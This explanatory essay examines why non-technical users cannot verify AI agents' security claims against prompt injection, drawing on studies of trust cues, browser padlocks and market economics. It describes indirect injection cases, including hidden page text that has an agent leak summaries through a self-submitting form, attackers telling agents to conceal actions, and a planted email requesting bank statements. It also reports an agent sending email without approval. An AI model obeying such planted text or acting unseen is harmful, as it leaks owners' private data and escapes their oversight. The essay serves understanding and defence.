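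Real attempts are not independent. Sending an agent the same failed email 100 times may produce 100 failures, so the formula can overstate the danger. An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts. Attackers who don't care which victims they reach don't need to repeat attempts on the same agent. At a 1% success rate, one email to each of 100,000 mailboxes would mislead about 1,000 agents.

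A user's risk depends on how many attacks reach her, as well as how often they work. Good figures for the number of attacks are hard to find. Wei and colleagues cite a December 2025 report from the security company Palo Alto Networks as the first confirmed real-world prompt injection planted in outside content. So such attacks on ordinary mailboxes may still have been rare then, or victims may not have noticed them.

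Even an honestly reported success rate tends to make an agent look safer than it is when it comes from a fixed set of attacks. The developer can train against those attacks or similar ones, and criminals change their methods while the test stays the same. The change from blunt commands to social engineering shows how quickly a test can become outdated, because a model could resist almost all the commands and still be fooled by the staffing email. An attacker who knew that Sonnet 4.6 checked orders but accepted false facts would use false facts instead of orders. A fixed test is still useful for comparing two versions of a model, but the agent will probably do worse against real attackers than it did on the test.

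### Whether 99% is good enough

Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, described the company's defences for Atlas while calling prompt injection an unsolved problem. Willison, who has written about prompt injection for years, responded in October 2025 that "in application security 99% is a failing grade". A spam filter that catches 99% of junk is a good product because the remaining 1% is mostly a nuisance. Willison argues that a motivated attacker, however, looks for whatever gets past the guardrails, however obscure, and uses it. He also worries that "defence in depth", or stacking several imperfect protections, creates a false sense of security if an attacker can still get through.

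OpenAI, Anthropic and the British agency reply that a system can be worth using even if some attacks succeed, provided that it limits what a successful attack can do. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some callers will lie to the worker, and a few will succeed, so the company caps the refund in software that the worker cannot override.

Layers can also reduce the number of successful attacks. Suppose planted text misleads the model 3 times in 100, and a check on outgoing mail misses 1 in 10 of the thefts that follow. If the two failures are unrelated, the attacker succeeds 3 times in 1,000. But a message that looks enough like normal business to mislead the model may also get past the check, in which case the rate is closer to 3 in 100. Even at 3 in 1,000, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once.

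The disagreement is over whether detection that usually works is enough to justify letting an agent act inside a user's accounts. Willison objects to that, but he praised Atlas's logged-out mode, in which the agent has no accounts to misuse, and liked OpenAI's ability to respond quickly to new attacks. A customer of the password manager 1Password arrived at a similar view after installing OpenClaw on a main laptop and becoming alarmed by how much it could access. The customer moved it to a separate computer and gave it its own email address and password account, as an employer would for a new hire. The separate computer limited the damage the agent could do to files and programs, and the separate email address kept it out of years of private mail, which no sandbox could have done.

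The reply is stronger for some accounts than for others. A $50 payment limit caps the loss from a misled shopping agent, and the user may get the money back. The harm from a breach of the owner's mailbox has no such cap, because a confidential letter can't be recalled once it has leaked. Layered defenses still protect her against mass attacks, where cutting the success rate by 90% means 90% fewer victims. They protect her much less against an attacker who has targeted her business and has time to keep trying.

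### Reading OpenAI's page on dots

OpenAI's main account of these protections is *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), which it published the day it launched dots. The introduction and headings contain several assurances that sound alike but differ in strength. Some describe an enforced limit, which holds even when an attacker has misled the model. Others describe a tendency (how the model or a safeguard usually behaves) or an intention (what the company is trying to achieve). OpenAI's help pages make more statements, which Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) collected when dots became able to use saved passwords.

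| OpenAI's statement | Where it appears | Kind | What a user can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Each dot has its own computer" | Dots page | Enforced limit | A misled dot does not start out with access to the files on the user's laptop |
| A dot works across "the apps you choose to connect" | Dots page | Enforced limit | An app connection the user never made is not available to misuse, but a connected one is |
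| The model does not see a password that comes from 1Password | Help pages | Enforced limit | The model cannot reveal that password, though the dot can still use the account |
| Defences "help reduce the risk" of malicious instructions but "do not eliminate it" | Help pages | Tendency | Attacks work less often, by an unknown amount |
| "A model built to understand what you mean" | Dots page | Intention | Nothing about how often the model misunderstands |
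| OpenAI will help "keep important decisions in your hands" | Dots page | Intention | Nothing until OpenAI defines which decisions are important |

Even the enforced limits depend on OpenAI having built them correctly, but an outside expert could test them by trying to break them. One clear failure would disprove the claim that the limits are enforced, while a claim that defences reduce risk could still be true after a successful attack.

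Some statements are harder to classify, such as the page's section headed "A separate check before dots act". If ordinary software runs that check before every action, the requirement to run it is an enforced limit. But the check's ability to detect a theft may still be only a tendency, especially if another language model does the checking. "Custom Rules", which let users set their preferences, raise a similar question. Suppose an owner sets a rule that her dot must never send an attachment without asking. If software outside the model blocks the attachment, the rule holds whatever a planted email says. If the dot only receives the rule as more text to read, the planted email may override it.

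According to OpenAI's help pages, the user has to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as transferring money or changing a password. That would be a strong limit if the software could recognise every transfer page at every bank, but it is weaker if it depends on the model recognising that it is about to move money. For payments and bookings, OpenAI says only that it designed the dot to ask first, which doesn't guarantee that it will.

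OpenAI's launch page, *Introducing dots*, includes the heading "You're always in control". How far this is true of the sign-in process depends on what "control" means. According to Xcelcor, the user checks the web address and approves the login once. The dot then stays signed in until the session expires, so it can return to the account without asking again.

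## Why ordinary users cannot check the claims

An engineer could test a security claim by planting instructions in an email and watching what the agent does with them. The small-business owner will not do that. To judge the claim, she would have to understand it, find out in use whether it holds, and have some reason to think that a company with a weaker product could not make the same claim. Even a perfect plain-English explanation of sandboxing would only help her understand what a company was promising. She still would not know whether the promise was true.

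### What people take the words to mean

No published study seems to have tested directly whether people without technical training understand what a sandbox does or what prompt injection is. The nearest research is mostly about what agents and chatbots do with personal data.

For *PrivWeb*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people in China who had used agents that operate a browser or a whole computer. Many had no clear idea what data the agents collected or who received it. Some guessed that companies trained models on their data or stored it on cloud servers, but they had no evidence. One participant thought documentation probably existed but said they would never read it because they lacked "the time, energy, or the expertise" to judge it.

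All 15 participants had degrees, 11 of them postgraduate, and some used agents for technical work such as reviewing code. If they were unsure, the small-business owner is unlikely to do better, although 15 interviews are too few to show how common the confusion is. The researchers also counted as a mistake the belief that an agent could collect company files from a laptop. That belief is wrong about an agent confined to a browser page but can be right about one installed on the laptop, and this dependence on the product makes the question harder for everyone.

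Studies have also found that chatbot users often misunderstand how their data is handled. Most people in a British survey, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), did not know that companies could train models on their data or that they could opt out. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) found that participants misunderstood "local-only processing", which keeps data on the user's own device. They did not seem to distinguish between their device and a company's servers. OpenAI's statement that each dot has its own computer tells such users very little, because they cannot tell what the company is keeping separate from what.

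People know more about failures they can see. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) gave 960 US participants scenarios about a fictional chatbot, covering 12 kinds of failure. Participants were widely aware of failures that show up in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often unaware of those that come from a developer's earlier choices, such as how it collected its data. The study left out attacks through adversarial prompts, the category closest to prompt injection, because it overlapped with others. For comparison, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) interviewed and surveyed software practitioners and found that they also often understood agents mainly through what they could see.

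Some users ask the right questions. In the posts Ma and colleagues analysed, one OpenClaw user wanted to know whether the agent could touch anything outside its workspace "indirectly". Another had noticed that a written rule is not the same as an enforced limit, and described the agent's configuration as "a set of instructions your agent follows with full permissions". Users who assume that every setting is enforced would have no reason to check which ones are.

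Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026) argue in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* that jargon in security reports prevents many non-technical users from understanding the threats, and that those who do understand them often lack clear instructions or the skills to follow them. They cite an analysis of 435,207 public posts by non-experts, who largely struggled to solve security and privacy problems without help.

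### Private windows and padlocks

Web browsers provide a better-documented precedent, since their makers have spent years explaining security features to the general public.

A browser's private mode limits the traces left on the user's device but does little to hide the user from websites. For *Your Secrets Are Safe* (2018), Wu, Gupta and colleagues surveyed 460 people, 86.5% of whom had no technical background. They tested 13 explanations of private mode, 12 based on the text that real browsers displayed and one a control, and asked questions about 20 scenarios. Participants were nearly always right about effects on their own machine, with 99.3% knowing that downloaded files remain and 94.8% knowing that the browser does not keep the history in its menu. But 56.3% wrongly believed that nobody could link their searches to them while they were logged in to an account, and 40.2% that nobody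 could estimate their location.

The browsers' explanations did little to correct this. Only two, both from desktop versions of Chrome, led to better answers than the control. The researchers concluded that people learn from interaction. Users can see that a downloaded file is still there, but they can't see a search company add a query to their account. A sandbox can cause a similar error, because it protects the laptop while much of the danger is in the connected mailbox.

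The padlock that browsers used to show beside a web address meant only that the connection to the site was secure, not that the site was honest. Three Google researchers, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark (2022), surveyed 1,880 US users of Google's Chrome browser for *It builds trust with the customers*. Only 11% thought the padlock promised a secure connection and nothing else. Another 59% expected other protections as well, and 30% expected something different instead, such as protection from phishing.

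The 11% figure is strict, because respondents chose from a list and anyone who ticked the vague phrase "the website is secure" as well as the correct answer counted as expecting too much. The more worrying result is that 51% thought the padlock meant it was safe to enter data on the site, when phishing sites can have padlocks too. In slides about the study, von Zezschwitz and colleagues cited a security company's finding that 82.7% of phishing attacks in early 2021 used the certificates that produce a padlock. *Do you know what the padlock icon on your web browser means?* (Carroll, 2023) reported that only 5% of adults in a later British study knew what the padlock meant.

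The misunderstanding affected what people said they would do. The Google researchers showed each respondent a mock-up of an unfamiliar online shop. When the page showed the padlock, 74% said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 50% when the same page did not. Among respondents who mentioned the padlock when judging the shop, 88% of those who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it. People probably look harder at an icon in a survey than they would while shopping, as the researchers acknowledge, so the effect on real purchases may be smaller.

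The browser padlock correctly indicated a protected connection, but people took it to mean that the site was safe. Critics warned as early as 2002 that it gave this impression, and two decades of familiarity did not solve the problem. "Runs in a sandbox" is also a true statement about one part of a system, and people will probably read it at least as broadly.

### When nothing seems to have gone wrong

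People learn to use many things safely without understanding them, because they notice the consequences of their mistakes. A cook can learn that a pan is hot by touching it, without knowing chemistry. With an agent, the user may never notice the consequences of a mistake, or may notice them too late to connect them to the agent.

The University of Washington gives an example from its researchers' work on browsers with built-in agents. A user asks for a summary of a safe web page that has a malicious page embedded in it. Hidden text in the embedded page tells the agent to put its summary into a form that submits itself. If the attack works, the user can receive exactly the summary she asked for, while the attacker receives a copy of its contents. Some attackers also tell the agent not to mention the action to the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which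 analysed attacks from a public competition, lists this as a separate strategy called hidden execution.

The theft of the owner's bank statements might leave a message in her sent folder, but she uses an agent so that she can spend less time looking through her mail. If a criminal uses the statements months later to impersonate her, she may just as easily suspect her bank, her accountant or an old password.

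It can be equally hard for users to tell when a safeguard is failing. According to *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025), many agent products show users that a sandbox exists but not its condition, such as how old it is or whether anyone has detected a leak. The paper proposes displaying that information, but warns that a poor measure could make a broken sandbox look healthy. Users may also be unable to tell when a safeguard is working. If a monitor removes a planted instruction without telling the account owner, the owner sees the same thing as if there had been no attack.

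A user learns very little about whether her agent is safe from months without trouble. Suppose that half of all agents are safe, with a 0.1% chance of a theft in any month, and half are unsafe, with a 2% chance. The chance of six months without a theft is 0.999^6, or 99.4%, for a safe agent and 0.98^6, or 88.6%, for an unsafe one. After six such months, the chance that hers is safe has risen from 50% to only 99.4 ÷ (99.4 + 88.6), or about 53%. If she would notice only one theft in four, six months in which she notices none would raise it to only 51%. Five years without a theft would raise it to 76%, but by then the developer would probably have replaced the model many times.

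The developer is in a much better position to check the claims than the owner, who has only her own mailbox as evidence. If a million people used the unsafe agent, about 20,000 thefts would occur in a month, and the developer would probably hear about some of them. It also has its own test results and records of what its monitors blocked.

### A market for lemons

Economists call something an experience good if buyers can judge its quality only by using it, like a restaurant meal. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix, because the patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the organ was diseased. An AI agent has both kinds of quality. Its owner can tell within a week whether its replies to customers are any good, but cannot tell from using it how well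 it resists planted instructions.

Sellers in such a market know more than buyers, and George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) showed how this can drive good products out. Its main example was used cars, where "lemon" is American slang for a bad one. The same reasoning applies to agents. Suppose that half of them are safe, that their makers know which, and that the monthly values and costs are as follows.

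| | Safe agent | Unsafe agent |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the buyer | $20 | $4 |
| Cost to supply | $14 | $2 |
| Gain from a sale if buyers can tell them apart | $6 | $2 |
| Supplier's profit at a price of $12 | −$2 | $10 |

If buyers could tell safe agents from unsafe ones, both would sell, at different prices. Buyers who cannot will pay at most the average value, which is ½ × $20 + ½ × $4 = $12. A safe agent costs $14 to supply, so its maker loses $2 on each sale and leaves the market. Buyers then realise that only unsafe agents remain and will pay no more than $4. Suppliers of unsafe agents can still make a profit, but people who would have paid $15 for a safe agent cannot buy one, even though a supplier could have made money at that price.

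This outcome depends on the share of agents that are safe. If that share is *s*, buyers will pay up to 20*s* + 4(1 − *s*) dollars, which covers the $14 cost once *s* reaches 62.5%. Safe suppliers can then stay, though buyers still pay them no more than they pay the unsafe ones.

Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), applied Akerlof's idea to computer security. He used an example of 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 to explain why bad security products tend to drive out good ones even in competitive markets. He also gave an explanation that does not depend on buyers' ignorance. In markets where an early lead attracts more users and makes it hard for them to leave, a company gains more by being first than by being secure. Anderson described the resulting attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and considered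 it perfectly rational. The market for agents may also reward an early lead, since a user who has connected six accounts to one agent and taught it her routines will be reluctant to start again with another.

Agents differ in ways that buyers cannot see. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026) examined seven browsers with built-in agents. The same-origin policy stops one website from reading another's content, so a recipe page cannot read the bank page open beside it. The seven browsers would look much the same to a shopper, but they varied widely in how their agents could handle web content. In the least restrictive, a malicious site that succeeded with a prompt injection could use the agent to get around the policy.

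### The trust vacuum

Together these obstacles produce a trust vacuum, in which users must decide about access without usable evidence on whether the agent is safe. OpenAI and independent researchers publish attack success rates, but a user deciding whether to give an agent access to her email would need to find a figure for the product she is using, know that indirect attacks are the ones that matter for email, and work out what a 3% success rate means without knowing how many attacks to expect.

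Some products have had very little public evidence for users to check. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of what developers disclose about their agents, found no safety evaluations specific to the agent and no third-party testing for Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet was also among the most autonomous products in the index. Perplexity had published research on reducing prompt injection, but not how it had evaluated Comet's safety or what the results were.

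Expert tools can give conflicting answers. Zheng and colleagues cite an analysis of 67,453 submissions to the public marketplace for OpenClaw's skill files, in which three scanners looked for malicious skills. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, more than 80% were flagged by only one, and just 0.69% by all three. The scanners look for different things, so their disagreement does not make them useless. But a cautious user could get a clear answer from one scanner and the opposite answer from another.

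### How well the model fits

Akerlof's model omits a good deal, including some factors that favour the user. One is that security in software is largely a fixed cost, whereas making a physical product well adds to the cost of every unit. If protecting an agent costs $12 million a month, that is $12 per user for a company with a million users and 12 cents for one with 100 million. Spending on safety would therefore not force a large developer out of the market, but the developer would still earn nothing extra from it if buyers could not see the difference.

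The model also assumes that sellers know exactly what they are selling. OpenAI and Anthropic both admit that they cannot guarantee protection against prompt injection, so their own knowledge is incomplete, though they still know much more than their customers.

The example assumes that buyers are suspicious: they know that half of all agents are unsafe and refuse to pay more than $12. Real buyers may be more trusting, since the padlock study suggests that many people take a narrow assurance for a broad one. If buyers believed that every agent was safe and paid $18, suppliers of safe agents would stay and make $4 a sale, while suppliers of unsafe ones would make $16. The market would look healthy, but it would reward suppliers of unsafe agents even more than it does when buyers are suspicious.

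If buyers value safety, companies with safe products have a reason to prove it. Lecture notes from MIT present this "full disclosure principle" as roughly the inverse of the lemons problem. The seller with the best product publishes proof of quality, which makes the others look worse, so the next best publishes too, until buyers take publishing nothing as a sign of a bad product. This works only if buyers can verify the proof and notice when it is missing, and someone who has never heard of a safety evaluation will not think less of Comet for lacking one.

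Reputation also gives buyers some protection, without requiring technical knowledge. Companies such as OpenAI and Meta have a lot to lose from a public scandal, and Akerlof included brand names among the institutions that counteract the lemons problem. But a theft damages a company's reputation only if someone discovers it and traces it to the agent, so reputation should discourage conspicuous failures more than ones that are hard to detect.

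Repeat business has a similar weakness, because it pushes developers to fix the problems that subscribers notice. A subscriber who pays $20 a month can leave at any time over slow replies, bad summaries or constant requests for approval. If a developer made its agent ask for approval less often, she would feel the benefit the same day but might never learn of the added risk. Competition for subscribers could therefore weaken security in some respects while improving nearly everything else about the product.

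Large business buyers are better able to hold developers to their claims. A bank or hospital can hire specialists to attack an agent before buying it and can write security terms into the contract. If the developer responds by training the model better, people on the consumer plan may get the improvement too. Consumers gain less from protections that depend on a company's own security staff, such as reviews of the agent's logs.

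Even expert testing has limits. In Anderson's deliberately simple example, a product has a million bugs, and an attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds one. A defender with 10 million hours finds 100,000, but there is only a 10% chance that these include the attacker's bug. Anderson accepted that the defender's odds improve if few bugs affect security or if one repair removes many. A large buyer can still expose careless work, and that alone would drive the worst products off the market.

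Liability can work even when customers cannot tell which product is safer, because it gives the company a reason to care about safety. Anderson's example was fraud at cash machines. In the United States, when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but used the money more effectively, and they had much less fraud.

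The customers in that comparison could not inspect a cash machine's security in any of the four countries, but they were better protected where the bank paid for its failures. A similar arrangement for agents is easiest to imagine with payments, where a missing $500 appears on a statement and someone has to absorb the loss. It would be much harder with the owner's mailbox, because she would first have to discover that a confidential letter had leaked and then prove which of the people and programs with access had leaked it.

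## The cues people use instead

The small-business owner has to decide whether to give an agent access to her mailbox long before anyone settles who should pay for a leak. She can't answer "is this agent secure?", so she will probably answer an easier question, such as "does it work well?" or "do I know the company?" The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick called this attribute substitution, and argued that people often don't notice they are doing it. A trust cue is the easily seen feature she bases her answer on, such as a logo or a week of good replies to customers.

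### How a cue becomes a judgement

Sundar (2008), in *The MAIN Model*, a chapter on how young people judge what they find online, describes how a cue in the interface can lead to a judgement. The cue brings to mind a rule of thumb, or heuristic, which the person uses to make the judgement. For instance, a long message can trigger the rule "length implies strength", and the reader concludes that the argument is good without having followed it. This happens only if the reader notices the cue and the rule comes easily to mind and seems relevant to the decision.

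People can apply such rules deliberately, but Sundar thought they more often do so without realising it and can say afterwards only that a message felt credible. In focus groups for *User Disbelief in Privacy Paradox*, Gambino, Kim, Sundar and colleagues (2016) asked people to explain their privacy behaviour online. Participants had often acted with little thought, and some were surprised when the researchers confronted them with what they did.

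Sundar described heuristics as generalisations that people refine with experience. Someone who trusted long messages but kept finding them uninformative would eventually stop trusting them. An account owner may never find out about a theft from her mailbox, so she gets no such correction about security and has to rely on rules she learned elsewhere.

One such rule is that machines are precise and impartial, which Sundar called the machine heuristic. In an experiment he ran with Clifford Nass, people rated identical news stories more highly when they thought a computer had chosen them than when they thought news editors had. He and Jinyoung Kim later applied the idea to personal data in *Machine Heuristic* (2019). They asked 160 people to buy a plane ticket through a chat agent presented as either a machine or a human. When the agent asked for a credit card number, participants reported whether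 they intended to provide it. Those who strongly believed that machines are superior were more willing to give it to the machine. The type of agent made no difference to the others, according to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*. Sundar suggested that people think machines have no interest in gossip or theft, but warned that the people who run the machines may be interested in both.

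People's fear of having other humans read their conversations also shows in how they choose between subscription plans. For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Jennifer Zou (2026) of the company Profound asked 1,999 US adults who use AI assistants to choose between hypothetical plans. Zou estimated from their choices that they would pay $11.20 a month to stop people reviewing their conversations, but only $2.97 to stop a company training models on them.

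The machine heuristic is partly right about agents. An agent will not read the owner's letters out of curiosity or sell them to a competitor for its own gain. But an outsider can still mislead it. If a supplier's email contains a line of white text asking for bank statements, the agent may take it for an instruction, whereas a human assistant who found it would probably be suspicious.

### Good work

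The cue users see most often is a finished task. A business owner sees the agent send her customers sensible replies and infers that it is competent, then that it is careful, and perhaps that she can safely give it access to another account.

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people in the United States use an agent for the first time. Twenty-five had at least a bachelor's degree, and most used AI chatbots often. Each had two 20-minute sessions with either Manus or Operator, the OpenAI product that later became part of ChatGPT agent. The researchers assigned tasks from a set of three: planning a holiday, making slides, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. Participants thought aloud as they worked and answered questions afterwards.

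Participants were impressed even when they could not finish the task. Fourteen of the 31 ran into at least one malfunction. When Operator froze without an error message, some blamed the website, their computer or themselves. Making slides with Manus scored 90.6 on a 100-point usability scale, though almost none of them were ready to present the slides it had made. Novelty may explain some of this goodwill. Still, one participant did not want to hand over a Google login, and Shome and colleagues say one of the products' main faults is that they "presume trust" before demonstrating competence or security.

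*Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition-Affect-Conation Framework* (Du, 2026) reports a survey of 436 people who had used OpenClaw, recruited through a survey platform and online communities for AI tools. Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale. Du then fitted a statistical model in which perceptions of the agent shape attitude and distrust, which in turn shape the intention to keep using it. A coefficient of 0.32 means that when one score is one standard deviation higher, the other is typically 0.32 standard deviations higher, with the model's other factors held constant. The coefficient with intention was 0.49 for attitude and −0.22 for distrust. The last column of the table gives the product of the coefficients along each path.

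| What the user perceives | Coefficient | Implied link to intention |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage over other tools | 0.32 with a good attitude | +0.16 |
| Intelligence | 0.27 with a good attitude | +0.13 |
| Personalisation | 0.21 with a good attitude | +0.10 |
| Risk | 0.28 with distrust | −0.06 |
| Privacy concern | 0.24 with distrust | −0.05 |
| Opacity | 0.19 with distrust | −0.04 |

In this group, thinking OpenClaw was useful counted for more than twice as much as thinking it was risky. The survey probably understates how much risk matters to the public, because people put off by the risks would not have installed OpenClaw. Du's respondents were also unusually educated (59% had a postgraduate degree). They answered only once, so the model cannot establish that their perceptions came before their intentions. People who had already decided to keep using the agent may have overstated its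 intelligence.

Advertising more abilities does not seem to have the same effect as seeming clever. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 US Reddit users an AI assistant next to a post. The assistant displayed one function or three, with or without a panel explaining its output. Participants who saw three functions thought the assistant could do more, but neither the extra functions nor the explanation reliably made it seem more intelligent or trustworthy. Regardless of the display, participants who found the assistant intelligent also tended to think it capable, principled and concerned with their interests. Being good at summaries does not make an assistant principled, so this looks like one favourable impression spreading to others, but the study measured all these opinions at the same time and cannot show which came first.

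An agent's past work is a fair guide to its risk of ordinary mistakes. An agent that has handled 200 invoices correctly is less likely to misread the next one than an agent that got 20 of them wrong. But this record is a poor guide to the risk from planted instructions, because the 200 invoices may not have contained any.

### A familiar name

An account owner who recognises the company behind an agent may infer that the company has competent engineers and too much to lose to be careless. Zou asked respondents to rank assistants by how much they trusted the companies behind them. Among people who knew of ChatGPT but did not use it, 54% ranked it in their top three. The equivalent figures were 60% for Google's Gemini and 41% for Claude.

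Respondents had heard of about six of the eight assistants on average. If they ranked only the ones they knew, at random, each would reach the top three about half the time, so 54% is a mild preference at most. The gap between users and non-users was larger, with 76% of Claude's users ranking it in their top three, 35 points more than non-users. Using Claude may have raised their trust, or people who already trusted it may have been more likely to try it.

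Software professionals also rely on their trust in a tool or vendor. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 57.0% of practitioners who answered questions about permissions said this trust, whether based on experience or reputation, made them more likely to grant a request.

A large company can afford a security team, and a known name helps the owner avoid apps that criminals publish under invented names. But one brand covers many products. People formed their opinion of ChatGPT mostly by asking it questions, when the worst outcome was a wrong answer, and may apply the same opinion to a dot that can send their email. Even a single OpenAI model can resist some kinds of attack much better than others.

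### What other people use

Popularity can reassure people who know nothing else about a product. Sundar called the rule behind this the bandwagon heuristic, meaning that if others think something is good, then I should too. In a study he ran with Nass, people liked a set of news stories more when they were told other readers had chosen it than when they thought editors had. OpenClaw's popularity count is very visible. By the time Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) wrote *Assistant or Actor?*, over 370,000 people had given the project a star on GitHub, roughly equivalent to a bookmark.

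There is less evidence that such counts lead people to connect their accounts. The nearest example is a software developer in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) who described giving the same prompt to two agents and feeling more confident when their answers were similar. This is reasonable if the agents make different mistakes, but two agents that read the same poisoned web page could repeat the same falsehood.

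Popularity is better evidence that an agent does its job well than that it is secure. If a million people keep using an agent to book restaurants, it is probably good at booking them, because each user can see whether they got a table. They can't see whether it leaked their email, so a million satisfied users may know no more about that than one. Some of them also chose the agent because others had. Popularity does attract security researchers, who find and publish faults that would go unnoticed in an obscure product, but it also attracts criminals.

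### A fluent and friendly manner

An agent that writes clearly and confidently seems competent, and one that chats pleasantly seems to be on the user's side. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of how 303 people thought while working with agents, draws on older psychology to argue that fluency makes even an agent's malicious suggestions persuasive, and that a conversational style leads users to treat the agent as a partner.

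More recent experiments suggest a weaker effect. Mao and colleagues found that people who saw the assistant as humanlike also tended to think it had their interests at heart. But after the researchers controlled for perceived intelligence, seeing it as humanlike was not reliably linked to thinking it competent or principled. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, made a chatbot more humanlike and tested it in several countries. People in every country saw it as more human, but a design that raised trust in one country could lower it in another. Sundar's theory offers one possible reason. A human manner makes an interface seem less like a machine, so it may weaken the belief that the system is impartial while strengthening the sense of being with someone.

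Clear language is some evidence that an agent has understood a request, which matters when a misunderstanding could lead it to send a customer the wrong message. But it is almost no help in judging whether someone else has manipulated the agent.

### Watching it work

Many agents show their work as they do it, in a running list of steps or a small picture of a browser. A user who can watch may infer that nothing is happening out of sight, or that she would notice if something went wrong.

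Participants in Shome and colleagues' study disagreed about Manus, which reported every click. Some enjoyed watching it work. Others ignored the reports and waited for the result, and one complained of "non-stop spewing". People who wanted to follow along often couldn't, because important steps went by quickly among hundreds of trivial ones. One participant did not know whether "clicking element" described normal operation or a fault. Seeing the work could also lower confidence. One participant became pessimistic about the outcome after watching Operator produce computer code instead of slides.

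*Let the Agent Do It?*, a study based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, found that people who build software also relied on visible evidence, such as changed files, logs and the reasoning that the agent displayed. One interviewee understood only the output and "observable things". In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents did, yet 62.6% sometimes doubted that the agents were doing what they claimed. Two thirds checked the logs or reasoning, but 42.1% said they cut this short or skipped it because of time, fatigue or too much information.

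Unlike the owner, they can usually check the result by reading the changed code and running it, and 73.9% reviewed changes by hand. Their ability to check is more limited outside their own field. A developer in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* released a feature written in Go, a programming language he or she had barely learned, after reading every line and finding that they "looked legit". The owner is in a similar position whenever she watches an agent work through a settings page.

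The reliability of a display of an agent's actions depends on whether ordinary software or the model itself produces it, though the two can look identical on the screen. If ordinary software records each message sent and each file opened, the owner can look for a recipient she doesn't recognise. If the model writes its own account, an attacker who has misled the model may be able to influence that account as well.

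### How private the task feels

People are warier of giving an agent some tasks than others, whoever made it. They worry that something could go wrong when a task involves money, health or an email to someone important, but not when it involves a shopping list. Zou found that users would pay $9.45 a month to keep human reviewers out of their least sensitive conversations and $15.24 for the most sensitive. In the simulated assistant study, people were similarly cautious and were least willing to grant permissions for finance.

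Pochampally and colleagues tested this with a real agent, OpenClaw. In sessions of about 45 minutes, 20 undergraduates completed five tasks with the agent and rated it from 1 to 5 after each one. All of them studied computer science and had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or anything similar.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
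| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing a draft, and all 20 students objected, including one who acknowledged having told it to send the message. Most thought the email itself was adequate or good. The researchers use the term "delegation regret" for this unhappiness that the agent acted without approval, as opposed to unhappiness with the quality of its work. Several students had a milder reaction of the same kind after the scheduling task, when they discovered that the agent had saved a file without mentioning it.

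Pochampally and colleagues had rated the assignment check as the task with the highest stakes, yet the students treated it much like the schedule. The agent only identified the right file, so the students could check it before submitting. The researchers suggest that trust falls when an action is both irreversible and visible to other people, though they acknowledge that the two tasks differed in too many ways to be sure. The email also had the lowest success rating, so some of the lost trust may have been due to quality. The students worked with invented documents and a test account, so they might have reacted more strongly to a real professor or inbox.

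Their instinct was good, since sending is when information leaves the owner's control, but it is less reliable for reading. The folder in the first task also held receipts and financial aid records. Several students noticed that the agent had opened documents unrelated to the deadline, yet the task received one of the highest trust ratings. A task that seems harmless can also be dangerous because of what else the agent can access. If the owner asks for a soup recipe and the recipe page contains planted instructions, an agent with access to her mailbox could use it to carry them out.

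Software practitioners are stricter about access. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, which products like Muse and dots depend on. They were mostly thinking of coding tools, which seldom need an inbox, so they lose little by refusing.

### When a shortcut is good enough

The owner has a business to run and no way to test her agent, so she isn't foolish to use cues. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that simple rules can be as accurate as elaborate calculation, or more so, when they suit the environment. In a well-known example from his work with Daniel Goldstein, American and German students had to say whether San Diego or San Antonio had more people. About two thirds of the Americans and all of the Germans chose correctly. Many of the Germans had heard only of San Diego and picked it for that reason,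 which worked because people hear more about large cities.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein measured how well recognition works as a cue using pairs in which a person recognises only one item. If choosing that item is right *R* times and wrong *W* times, the validity of the cue is *R* ÷ (*R* + *W*). A validity of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The same test for any trust cue is how often the option with the better cue is also the safer one in the decisions a user faces.

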